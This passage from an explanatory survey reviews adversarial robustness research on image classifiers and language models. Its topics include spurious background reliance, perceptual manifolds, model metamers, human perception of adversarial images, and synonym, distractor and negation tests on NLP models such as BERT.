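People know that slightly rotating or shifting an MNIST digit doesn't change which digit it is. So Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against a search that rotated and shifted each image before changing its pixels. These networks agreed with people on the relabelled digits more often than networks trained against pixel changes alone, but the ones among them trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary network. As the pixel limit grew, it also became harder to train a network that withstood both kinds of change. This is expected if some of the altered pictures show a different digit.

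### Backgrounds that survive the attack

In a photograph, the background can play the role of x₂. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) call a pattern spurious if it correlates with the label in the data but is not part of the true rule, and they call the features that determine the label core features. They found that robust training often makes a network rely more on spurious features. Many researchers had blamed brittleness on these features, which would suggest that robust training reduces a network's reliance on them.

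They began with a linear model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Only the core features determine the number, but the spurious ones are correlated with them. If the features follow a bell-shaped distribution, the average loss under the worst attack is

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖w‖)²

Here σ² is the ordinary mean squared error, ε is the attack's limit, c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. ‖w‖ is the size of the weights. It is the sum of their absolute values for an L∞ attack, their Euclidean length for an L2 attack, and the largest of those absolute values for an L1 attack, which limits the total change across all features.

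Without an attack, the best model ignores the spurious features. With one, it can pay to spread the weight more widely. Suppose the weights add up to 1, and there are two core features and three spurious ones. The value of ‖w‖ is then:

| Attack | All weight on the 2 core features | Weight spread evenly over all 5 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| L2 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| L∞ | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under L1 and L2 attacks, the attacker has to divide a fixed budget among all five features, so each one is perturbed less. If the attack is strong enough, this benefit outweighs the accuracy lost by using worse features. In simulations with L1 attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose until it matched their share of the features, which would be 60% in this example.

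Under L∞, spreading the weight across features brings no benefit, because the attacker can change every feature by the full limit at once. So the model ignored the spurious features when they were on the same scale as the core ones, but began to use them when Moayeri and colleagues made them larger. A feature with values three times as large needs only a third of the weight to have the same effect on the output, so a small change to it shifts the output a third as much. A background can be such a feature, since grass and water differ by far more than a few brightness levels.

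The added reliance on spurious features is harmful once their correlation with core features changes. When Moayeri and colleagues disturbed that correlation, a model trained on all the features lost more accuracy than one trained on the core features alone. Their theory assumes that the two kinds of feature occupy separate parts of the input. That assumption fits a background behind an object better than it fits colour, which may belong to both.

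They then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten trained under L2 and ten under L∞, against ordinary networks of the same two designs. One test used ImageNet-9, a set of pictures in nine broad classes with their backgrounds swapped. The more a network relies on backgrounds, the more accuracy it loses when the new background comes from a random class instead of the object's own class. Nine of the ten L2 networks and five of the ten L∞ networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary networks. In relative terms, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy and the ResNet-50 with the strongest L2 training lost 18.9%.

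Another test used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto scenes of land or water. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. Moayeri and colleagues replaced each network's final layer and trained only that layer to tell land birds from water birds. All ten L2 networks and six of the ten L∞ networks lost more accuracy than their ordinary counterparts when the background did not match the bird.

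Moayeri and colleagues also added noise to either the object or the background to see which the network relied on more. On a dataset with ten broad classes, robust training under either the L2 or L∞ norm made the object matter less relative to the background. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, this happened only under L2. They conjecture that with so many classes, smaller changes are enough to make one class's background resemble another's, so the spurious features are no longer large enough to survive an L∞ attack. Their theory does not explain why some L∞-trained networks relied on backgrounds less than ordinary networks did.

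In a last experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tested the reverse and found that learning a spurious feature, one unrelated to the objects in the pictures, can make a network more robust. They gave CIFAR-10 pictures a tint, mostly red for five of the classes and mostly green for the other five, and trained networks in the ordinary way. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25, or about 64/255, which is eight times the usual attack limit. On test pictures that kept the tint, accuracy was higher the more reliably the tint matched the class, both with and without an attack. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain without one.

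### Other attacks and natural shifts

A network that had learned the true rule would also withstand changes that nobody used in training. On MNIST, adversarial training gave little protection against such changes. A network trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel had a robust accuracy of 92% at that limit and 7% at 0.4. When Tramèr and colleagues let the attack change 25 pixels by any amount, its accuracy fell to 0%. A network trained against changes limited by L2 norm scored 40% in that test, but 1% against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Some of the altered digits may have deserved a new label, but that can hardly explain scores so close to zero. Tramèr and colleagues also cite three papers in which greater robustness under one norm reduced robustness to other small changes.

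Robust and standard networks are harder to compare fairly on natural distribution shifts, such as new backgrounds, poses or cameras, because robust networks are less accurate to begin with. The strongest L2 training in Moayeri and colleagues' set lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 75.8% to 56.1%. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) adjusts for this by dividing accuracy on shifted pictures by accuracy on ordinary ones. It builds on comparisons of over two hundred models by Taori and colleagues in 2020 and Miller and colleagues in 2021.

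Moayeri and colleagues found that the same ratio was about equal for robust and ordinary networks on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions to ImageNet pictures. It was lower for the robust networks on ObjectNet, which consists of photos people took of household objects in their own homes, often rotated or from unusual viewpoints. They attribute the difference to the backgrounds, because ObjectNet breaks the link between object and background, while corruptions leave it intact. But ObjectNet also changes pose and viewpoint, so the results on ImageNet-9, which swaps backgrounds, are better evidence for that explanation.

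More recent results are mixed. In *Generalist++* (2025), at the strongest level of corruption, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 correctly classified 75.2% of pictures from CIFAR-10 and 41.4% from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Robust networks can keep much of their accuracy under heavy corruption, but these tests do not show whether they rely on backgrounds.

*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports that adversarially trained networks were better at identifying birds from recordings that differed from the training data. It also cites earlier work in which adversarial training helped under correlation shifts, where the link between a feature and the label changes. Moayeri and colleagues found that it did harm under shifts of that type. Their theory allows for both outcomes because the effect depends on the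 norm and on the size of the spurious features. A gain in one domain therefore doesn't reliably predict a gain in another.

*Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found that a network's advantage under one degree of shift may not hold under a slightly stronger shift of the same type. Testing at only one strength can therefore rank two networks in the wrong order.

### Whether the perturbation set is to blame

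Someone who takes robustness as evidence of the true rule can reply that these failures come from badly chosen perturbation sets. The certified digit network supports this reply. People can turn most digits into others by changing each pixel by at most 0.4, so the network was certified to keep the same label under changes that should have altered it.

Similar doubts apply to photographs when large changes are allowed. Tramèr and colleagues note that some researchers have tried to make CIFAR-10 networks robust to changes of 32/255, which can turn a picture into one of another class. They also cite researchers who reliably fooled human labellers with changes of 25/255.

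*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested the reply on a leading CIFAR-10 network. Attacks made the network misclassify 2,629 of the test pictures, and people labelled the original and attacked versions. Their accuracy was 25% lower on average on the attacked versions, and at least 21% lower for every participant. With help from GPT-4, the researchers judged 727 of the attacked pictures invalid, either because the object had become unrecognisable or because the attack had added something that looked like an object of another class.

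Invalid test pictures therefore account for part of the measured failure. With those removed from the 10,000 in the test set, the network still fails on 1,902, about a fifth of the remainder. The true figure could be higher, because people checked only pictures to which the network gave a label different from the original. The study would have missed any error in which the attack changed the object but the network kept the original label.

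A smaller limit would make the labels more reliable, but it would also leave more shortcuts intact. Perturbations within the commonly used limits already leave backgrounds intact, and in the task with x₁ and x₂, every valid limit does the same for the wrong feature. A smaller limit does not fully prevent excessive invariance either, since MNIST networks trained with limits below 0.1 were worse than ordinary ones on the relabelled digits. Those digits lay outside the networks' own perturbation sets, so training had made the networks worse on inputs that their robustness test did not cover.

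The perturbation set could instead include larger changes that leave the correct label the same, such as a new background behind the same bird. ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds include such changes, but building them required someone to first mark which pixels belong to the object. Designers have to supply more of the true rule to build a better set, as the lemma on distances suggests.

Rauter and colleagues trained a network on ordinary adversarial examples together with 500 digits that a program had altered to change their class and ten people had then labelled. The network scored 79.0% against pixel changes and 71.0% on the handmade digits, compared with 88.9% and 57.9% for ordinary adversarial training. A standard network still did better on the handmade digits, at 80.0%. The human labels mattered because many of the program's own labels were wrong. When Rauter and colleagues retrained a standard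 network on the altered digits with the program's labels, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%.

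## Comparisons between robust networks and human perception

People supply the correct labels for photographs because no formula specifies which arrangements of pixels show a cat. The correct label is even harder to determine for an altered photograph. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that such an image probably no longer matches any real scene, so it is unclear what object it shows.

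Robust accuracy tests only images close to the test pictures, but a direct comparison with people can include images outside that range. Researchers can collect images that a network confidently calls cats, even ones far from any photograph, and see whether people would call them cats too. They can also show people images that fool the network and check whether people make the same mistakes.

### The set of images that a network calls a cat

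Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample from this set, they start with random pixel values and repeatedly adjust them in the direction that most increases the class's log-probability, clipping any value that leaves the permitted range. They stop when the confidence passes 90%.

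They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. A CIFAR-10 picture is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value, but a set of pictures may vary mostly along a few directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal axes, then

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Samples that vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others have a ratio of 3. If the three variances are 8, 1 and 1, the ratio is only about 1.5, because most of the variance is in one direction.

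The participation ratio, a measure of dimension, was about 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 0%, about 250 for the most robust networks and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A second measure, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the ordinary network, about 150 for the most robust ones and 20 to 24 for photographs. This method underestimates high dimensions, so the figures for the networks are lower bounds.

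Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently assign to a class exponentially many images that people would not put in it. Low resolution does not explain the gap, since on ImageNet an ordinary network's ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, had a ratio above 135,000, and the result was similar for "a photo of a bedroom" and a string of random letters.

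Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy had a clear negative correlation with dimension, although none of the networks was trained to reduce dimension. The samples also changed in appearance. The table shows four of the networks.

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Samples that people can recognise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 on average | none |
| 43.21% | from 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | none |
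| 60.04% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | dog, horse |
| 71.07% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | horse, dog, deer |

For most classes, samples from even the most robust networks looked like noise. The main directions in which a robust network's samples vary matched those of real photographs only slightly better than chance.

### What the correlation leaves open

Salvatore and colleagues propose that the size of these sets causes brittleness. If the "cat" set extends in nearly every direction, every picture of a dog has a "cat" image close by. They illustrate this with a simplified model in which the set is a filled ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the set is then approximately

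(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. With D = 3,072, they found that the squared distance falls from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions. Real networks show a similar trend, from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets to nearly 0 for the highest.

The correlation does not establish that the dimension is the cause. Adversarial training could reduce the dimension and improve robustness by separate routes, and the study did not test whether reducing the dimension directly improves robustness. The sampling method also links the two measurements. If a short step from random noise reaches the set, the samples are still almost random noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 dimensions. A ratio near 3,072 may therefore largely reflect the set's closeness to every random image.

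The 90% confidence threshold also affects the comparison. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident about test pictures, but robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident about those they classify correctly. A robust network's "horse" set may therefore exclude many ordinary photographs of horses, which would make the set smaller for a reason unrelated to human perception.

The distances in the study also don't match the scale of an adversarial attack. A change of 8/255 to every colour value has a squared length of about 3. The network with 71.07% robust accuracy still fails within that distance on more than a quarter of test pictures, because an attack only has to make a wrong class more likely than the right one, not raise its probability to 90%.

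The figure of 10 for photographs probably understates what people would accept as a cat, since they also recognise drawings and cartoons. A CIFAR-10 network has to divide its confidence among ten classes, with no option to answer "none of these", but it does not have to put over 90% in one class. If the task's domain contains only pictures of those ten kinds of object, the true rule does not cover noise. The noise samples are good evidence that the network's criteria for a cat differ from people's, even if they are not errors on the original task.

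### Images that a network treats as the same

Salvatore and colleagues judged their samples by eye. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, asked people to name what they saw. Metamers are physically different stimuli that produce the same response in some system, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. Feather and colleagues made metamers for networks in these steps:

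1. Show the network a photograph and record the activity of one of its layers.
2. Start from random noise and adjust the pixels until that layer responds as it did to the photograph.
3. Keep the result only if the match is far closer than for random pairs of pictures and the network gives both the same label.
4. Ask people to assign the image to one of 16 categories.

An image and its metamer produce nearly the same activations at one layer of the network, so they also produce nearly the same activations at every later layer, because each layer depends only on the ones before it. If the network discards only information that people also discard, people should be able to name the object in the metamer.

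For ten ordinary networks, people could name most metamers made from early layers but were close to chance on those from the last layers. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained on pictures with altered textures, a method that makes networks rely more on shape. A preference for shape is therefore not enough to make a network ignore the same things as people.

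Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise. This was true of all five adversarially trained networks when compared with ordinary ones, though metamers from the late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. The result agrees with the earlier finding that one can roughly reconstruct a picture from a robust network's internal representation, and it adds a measurement of what people recognise.

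However, more robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 networks, some adversarially trained and some not, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but most of it came from the difference between the two groups. Among 25 adversarially trained networks from a well-known robustness benchmark, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. With so few networks, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.1 and 0.6 would fit the data, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

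Two networks can be about equally robust and still differ in how closely they match human perception. This was true of two modified versions of AlexNet, an older image classifier. The first filtered out fine detail before each reduction in resolution. The second began with filters modelled on the first visual area of the primate brain and had noise added during training. Both were more robust than the original, to about the same degree, but people recognised the first version's metamers much more often than the second's.

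Feather and colleagues compare the images that people cannot tell apart with the images that a network responds to in the same way. A network is robust if it labels as "dog" every image that people cannot tell apart from a photograph of a dog. But it may also respond in the same way to many other images, including noise, and robustness does not limit those. The metamer test is a search for these extra images. Tramèr and colleagues did a similar search on a smaller scale, using digits that people relabelled.

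The extra images often seem to be peculiar to one network. Other networks usually failed to recognise an ordinary network's late-layer metamers, and the metamers that were hard for people were mostly hard for other networks too. Other networks recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks more often, which suggests that this training removes some of the quirks specific to a network. In similar experiments on speech, people picked the right word out of 793. Adversarial training usually made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but they still did worse than the network.

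Passing the metamer test would not show that a network had learned the human rule. Feather and colleagues note that a system that copied its input unchanged would pass, because its only metamer for a photograph is the photograph itself. The test can still rule networks out, and every network they tried failed it.

### How people do on the images that defeat the best network

A network might also fail because the attack has made the picture hard for anyone to recognise. As of April 2026, the highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, was 73.71% with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. That result came from a 2024 network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. On the same leaderboard, the network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%. The best result for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, was 42.66%.

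A later method seemed to beat the CIFAR-10 record by adding an operation to the same network. It scored 75.28% on AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of attacks, but an attack that approximated the gradient of the added operation reduced its score to 73.10%.

On average, people correctly classified about 64% of the 2,629 attacked pictures that this network got wrong. Assuming they would also have correctly classified the 7,371 attacked pictures that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The same calculation gives 85.31% for the language model GPT-4.

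The researchers also trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated the trend. The extrapolation levels off near 90%, which is also about where human performance lies. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ computing operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The researchers take the agreement between the two figures as a sign that humans and networks are both limited by pictures that no longer fit their labels.

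This comparison is suggestive, but the human figure is weak evidence. It comes from only three raters, all members of the research team. The study also acknowledges that the attack targeted the network rather than the raters. Their score therefore doesn't measure human robust accuracy, which would require searching for the changes that fool people most.

### Small changes that sway people

Nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain, so a search for image changes that fool people has to use networks as a substitute. Elsayed and colleagues created changes that fooled ten networks at once, because they expected these to be more likely to affect people too. They gave each network an initial layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. Each colour value could change by up to 32 levels out of 255, which is four times the usual limit and enough for people to notice.

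Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that cut short further processing, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned the added pattern upside down, which kept its strength and general appearance but removed most of its effect on networks. They also left out pictures with large lawns, because nearly all of those showed dogs and people might have used the grass to guess.

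The adversarial changes influenced people's answers. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same design in which people made 4 to 9 percentage points more errors (95% confidence interval) with the adversarial changes than with the upside-down pattern. But the changes may have caused some of these errors by hiding parts of the animal. In a version with no time limit, people still made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of the controls.

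Further experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues avoided this problem by using smaller changes and pairs of pictures. In one experiment, both pictures were versions of the same photograph, for instance of an omelette. One was changed to push networks towards "cat" and the other to push them towards "truck". People could look for as long as they liked before choosing the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others.

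People chose the picture that the networks favoured more often than chance, by 5 to 7 percentage points. The effect was detectable even when no colour value changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. At that size, people made the expected choice 52% of the time, while a network not used to create the changes made it 85.3% of the time. People made few errors when naming a single altered picture, even with changes of 16 levels.

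Researchers had earlier disagreed about more conspicuous images, such as patterns that look like television static but a network labels confidently. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) found that people could often predict the network's label. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) replied that people were making educated guesses from features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. With better controls, people's agreement with the network dropped almost to chance.

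That objection is weaker against the paired pictures. Both pictures in a pair come from the same photograph, and people chose differently depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks, so a general preference for the clearer picture cannot explain the result. The question is strange, though, and people may have interpreted it in different ways.

These results fit Ilyas and colleagues' claim that adversarial changes often contain real patterns from the target class. People seem slightly sensitive to some of the same patterns, but visible features almost always outweigh them. On this evidence, a brittle network differs from people partly in which patterns it uses and partly in how much weight it gives to faint ones.

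### When the oracle is imperfect

Goodfellow argued that mistakes should be judged against the correct answer, which people can also get wrong. For photographs, a workable standard is the label people give with unlimited time. By that standard, an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, and a person who calls it a dog after seeing it for 63 milliseconds is wrong.

Even with extra time, people misclassify some attacked pictures. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* judged 727 attacked pictures invalid, and for 39% of them, the network and most of the human raters chose the same wrong class. These pictures, about 280 in all, make up roughly one in nine of the network's failures on the robustness test, even though the network agreed with most of the raters.

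As with the altered digits, a robust accuracy can therefore be higher than a network that follows human judgement could achieve. On CIFAR-10, removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and people's estimated accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. But those pictures came from attacks on one network, and attacks on another would make different pictures invalid, so the data cannot show exactly which scores are too high.

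The number of invalid pictures also depends on how the panel's answers are combined. The study counted a picture as valid if two of the four raters, one of them GPT-4, gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. So a picture can keep its label even if three of the four raters misread it, whereas under the 70% rule used for the altered digits, the label would change if those three agreed on another one.

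A single correct label does not capture this disagreement. Suppose that after an attack, 55 people in a hundred see a horse and 45 see a deer. A network that answers "deer" with 55% confidence is much closer to the panel than one that answers "deer" with 99% confidence, but robust accuracy counts both as wrong. Comparing a network's confidence with the share of people who give each answer would distinguish the two networks. It would also show whether a small change to an image shifts the network's answers about as much as it shifts people's, or much more, as in the experiment with changes of 2 levels.

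## Language models tested with altered text

People barely notice some small changes to a photograph, but a careful reader can see even the smallest edit to a sentence, which adds, removes or replaces one character. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different pieces of text are never entirely indistinguishable.

Adding "not" to a film review can turn praise into criticism and so reverse the correct answer, while a complete rewrite may leave the verdict unchanged. Because the number of changed words is a poor guide to whether the correct answer has changed, a perturbation set for text has to be based on meaning. No formula measures meaning exactly, so researchers rely on dictionaries, numerical estimates of similarity and human judges.

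Attacks on text also search for failures differently. They try many replacement words and keep the ones that most push the model towards a wrong answer. They usually can't just follow the gradient, because swapping one word for another can't change the model's input by an arbitrarily small amount.

### Edits that keep the answer and edits that change it

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, distinguish two ways in which a model can go wrong on edited text. Let f be the model, O the oracle, x a text that the model classifies correctly and x′ the edited version:

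fickle: f(x′) ≠ f(x), although O(x′) = O(x)

obstinate: f(x′) = f(x), although O(x′) ≠ O(x)

An obstinate error is the text version of an invariance-based adversarial example, such as an altered digit that a network still reads as the original.

Their example comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. The premise is that employers are still driving, and the hypothesis is that employers have continued to operate motor vehicles. BERT, the language model from the logic-puzzle experiments, correctly answers that the premise implies the hypothesis. When clumsy synonyms replace two words, such as "incessant" for "continued", BERT changes its answer. When "employee" replaces "employers" in the hypothesis, BERT keeps its answer with 99.5% confidence, although the premise doesn't show that any employee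 drives.

Edits that preserve the correct answer test whether a model relies on things that should not matter, such as the choice of synonym, while edits that change the correct answer test whether it responds to things that should. Neither test is enough alone. For example, a model that gave every text the same answer would withstand every edit of the first kind but miss every edit of the second.

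### Synonym attacks that change the meaning

Altering a text is a fair test of a model only if the correct answer stays the same. Morris and colleagues checked whether this holds for two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, on models that label reviews as positive or negative. Both attacks replace words until the model changes its label, and use measures of similarity to reject words that would alter the meaning.

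These measures accept many alterations that change a text's meaning. TextFooler turned a film review that praised "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into one about "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, and negative is arguably the better label for the new text.

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below their proposed minimum of 4. A grammar checker also found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

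They then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It used a grammar checker and much higher similarity thresholds, which they had set with the help of human ratings. The average rating for meaning rose to about 4, and the attack almost stopped working on BERT:

| Task | Success of the original attack | Success of the stricter attack |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
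| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Inference (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Many of the original successes were probably not errors by the model. But the stricter limits also exclude many edits that preserve the meaning, because a good paraphrase may share few words with the original. Morris and colleagues say it is not yet known how well BERT would handle such paraphrases. A weak search is a less likely explanation for the low success rates. Under the same limits, GeneticAttack's more thorough search raised the success rate on single sentences only from 10.6% to 12.0%, while using about 160 times as many queries to the model.

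Some of the remaining failures are clear. BERT correctly labelled a review negative when it advised readers to skip "the film" and buy the soundtrack, but switched to positive when "film" was changed to "films". A single failure like this shows that BERT had not learned the true rule for reviews, though the low success rate suggests that such failures are much rarer than the original attacks implied.

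### Sentences that look like an answer

One way to avoid the problem with synonyms is to add irrelevant text without changing the original. Jia and Liang (2017) did this in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. For example, the answer to "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" is Prague, which appears in a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla. Jia and Liang added the sentence "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", which does not change the answer because it is about someone else.

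They produced such sentences in four steps:

1. Alter the question so that it asks about something else, by replacing nouns and adjectives with opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones.
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as another place.
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 handwritten rules.
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and discard any statement that conflicts with the real answer.

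The attack tried every approved sentence for a paragraph, up to five, and kept the one that lowered the model's score the most. Jia and Liang scored the models by F1, which measures how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. The average F1 over 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. On four of them, Jia and Liang also tried meaningless strings of ten words, chosen by search from common words and words in the question. These strings lowered the four models' average F1 to 6.7.

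People did much better. Their score fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under the main attack, partly because the attack counted the worst of up to five attempts. At least one of five groups of people is likely to make a mistake on any question, even without the added sentences. With one approved sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2.

The added sentence does not change the correct answer, but the error resembles an obstinate one because the models treated a sentence about Tadakatsu in 1881 as if it were about Tesla in 1880. Jia and Liang call this "overstability", in contrast with the oversensitivity of image classifiers to faint noise. A system that looks for the sentence that shares the most words with the question would make the same error. It would still do well on ordinary paragraphs, which rarely contain a second sentence that nearly matches the question.

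### Word overlap and word order

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for similar shortcuts in natural language inference. They suspected that models label a hypothesis as implied by the premise whenever the premise contains all its words. In the training set of MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, 2,158 examples support this shortcut and only 261 contradict it. In over half of those 261, the premise contains "not" or a similar word and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model could label them correctly using another shortcut.

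They tested three versions of the shortcut with a new dataset, HANS. Each version gives the wrong answer on sentence pairs like these:

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis that it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| All the words occur in the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| The words occur together and in order | The judges heard the actors resigned. | The judges heard the actors. |
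| The words form a complete part of the sentence | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

HANS contains 30,000 pairs, and the shortcuts give the right answer for half of them. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT. The models were almost always right on the half that agrees with the shortcuts, but their accuracy on the other half was below 10% in most cases. Guessing would give 50%, so scores this far below it are better evidence of a shortcut than scores near 50% would be.

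BERT scored 0% when the premise and hypothesis differed only in who did what to whom, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge." Yet McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. BERT seems to have had this information but not used it, probably because the training examples so rarely required it. The result resembles the one for logic puzzles, where BERT could represent the true rule but did not learn it in training.

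Another of the models, Decomposable Attention, receives no information about word order, so shuffling the words within a sentence cannot affect its answer. It still scored well on the ordinary MNLI test. If a robustness test shuffled the words and kept the original labels, this model would pass on every pair it had classified correctly, even when the new order reversed the meaning. ESIM, another model, reads words in order but scored near zero on the same parts of HANS, so it apparently made little use of the order.

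### An argument task on which accuracy fell to chance

Individual words can also be obvious cues. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) studied a task in which a model reads a claim and a reason and picks the assumption that connects them. For example, if the reason is that it is raining and the claim is that you should take an umbrella, the right assumption is that getting wet is bad and the wrong one is that getting wet is good.

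BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below untrained people. This surprised Niven and Kao, because many of the arguments depend on knowledge that is not in the text. They found that certain words, especially "not", were unevenly distributed between right and wrong assumptions. In 64% of the examples, only one of the two assumptions contained "not", and that one was right 61% of the time.

Niven and Kao trained BERT on the assumptions alone to see how much such cues could explain. Without a claim or reason, there was no argument to complete, but BERT's best run still scored 71%. Adding only the reasons raised the best score by four points, and adding only the claims raised it by two. Niven and Kao therefore attribute all of BERT's success to cues in the wording.

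They confirmed this by negating the claim in every test example and swapping the correct answer. For example, if the claim becomes that you should not take an umbrella, the correct assumption becomes that it is good to get wet. The new test set included both the original and edited versions, so every pair of assumptions appeared twice with opposite answers. A model that looked only at the assumptions would get one version right and the other wrong, and score exactly 50%.

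BERT, still trained on the original arguments, averaged 50% on this test, and the best of its 20 runs reached 53%. The original 77% was also the best of 20 runs, five of which had failed to train properly, but the median fell too, from 71% to 50%. Synonym replacement might well have missed the problem, because a model that picks the assumption with "not" in it gives the same answer however the claim or the reason is reworded.

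### Robust training that makes models miss real changes

Training a model to withstand edits that preserve the correct answer can make it worse at noticing edits that change that answer. Chen and colleagues tested this on MNLI with SAFER, a method that randomly replaces words with supposed synonyms throughout training. They then attacked the trained models in two ways. The synonym attack replaced any number of words with synonyms to try to change the model's answer. The antonym attack replaced one word with its opposite and succeeded if the model kept its answer.

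The table includes A2T, a milder method of adversarial training, and one version of balanced adversarial training, the remedy that Chen and colleagues propose. BERT and RoBERTa are language models of similar design.

| Model and training | Accuracy on unaltered text | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
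| BERT, SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT, balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER made both models much more resistant to synonyms and more likely to overlook antonyms. For BERT, accuracy on unaltered text hardly changed, so a researcher who measured only accuracy and resistance to synonyms would have seen a large improvement. When Chen and colleagues trained with smaller batches of examples, resistance to synonyms improved further and the antonym attack succeeded more often, which suggests the models were overfitting to the synonyms.

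They give the same explanation that Tramèr and colleagues gave for digits, that the measure of distance does not match the oracle. Swapping in an antonym changes one word, while the synonym attack may change them all, so the text with a different correct answer can be closer to the original. The synonym lists may add to the problem. SAFER drew its synonyms from numerical word representations that place words used in similar contexts close together. Opposites often occur in similar contexts too, so the training may have taught the models to ignore some differences that matter.

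The trade-off is not inevitable. A2T reduced the success of the synonym attack by over a third and left the antonym attack about as successful as before. Balanced adversarial training uses both kinds of edit. In its simpler form, it adds this term to the training loss:

α · d(x, x_syn) + β · max(0, m − d(x, x_ant))

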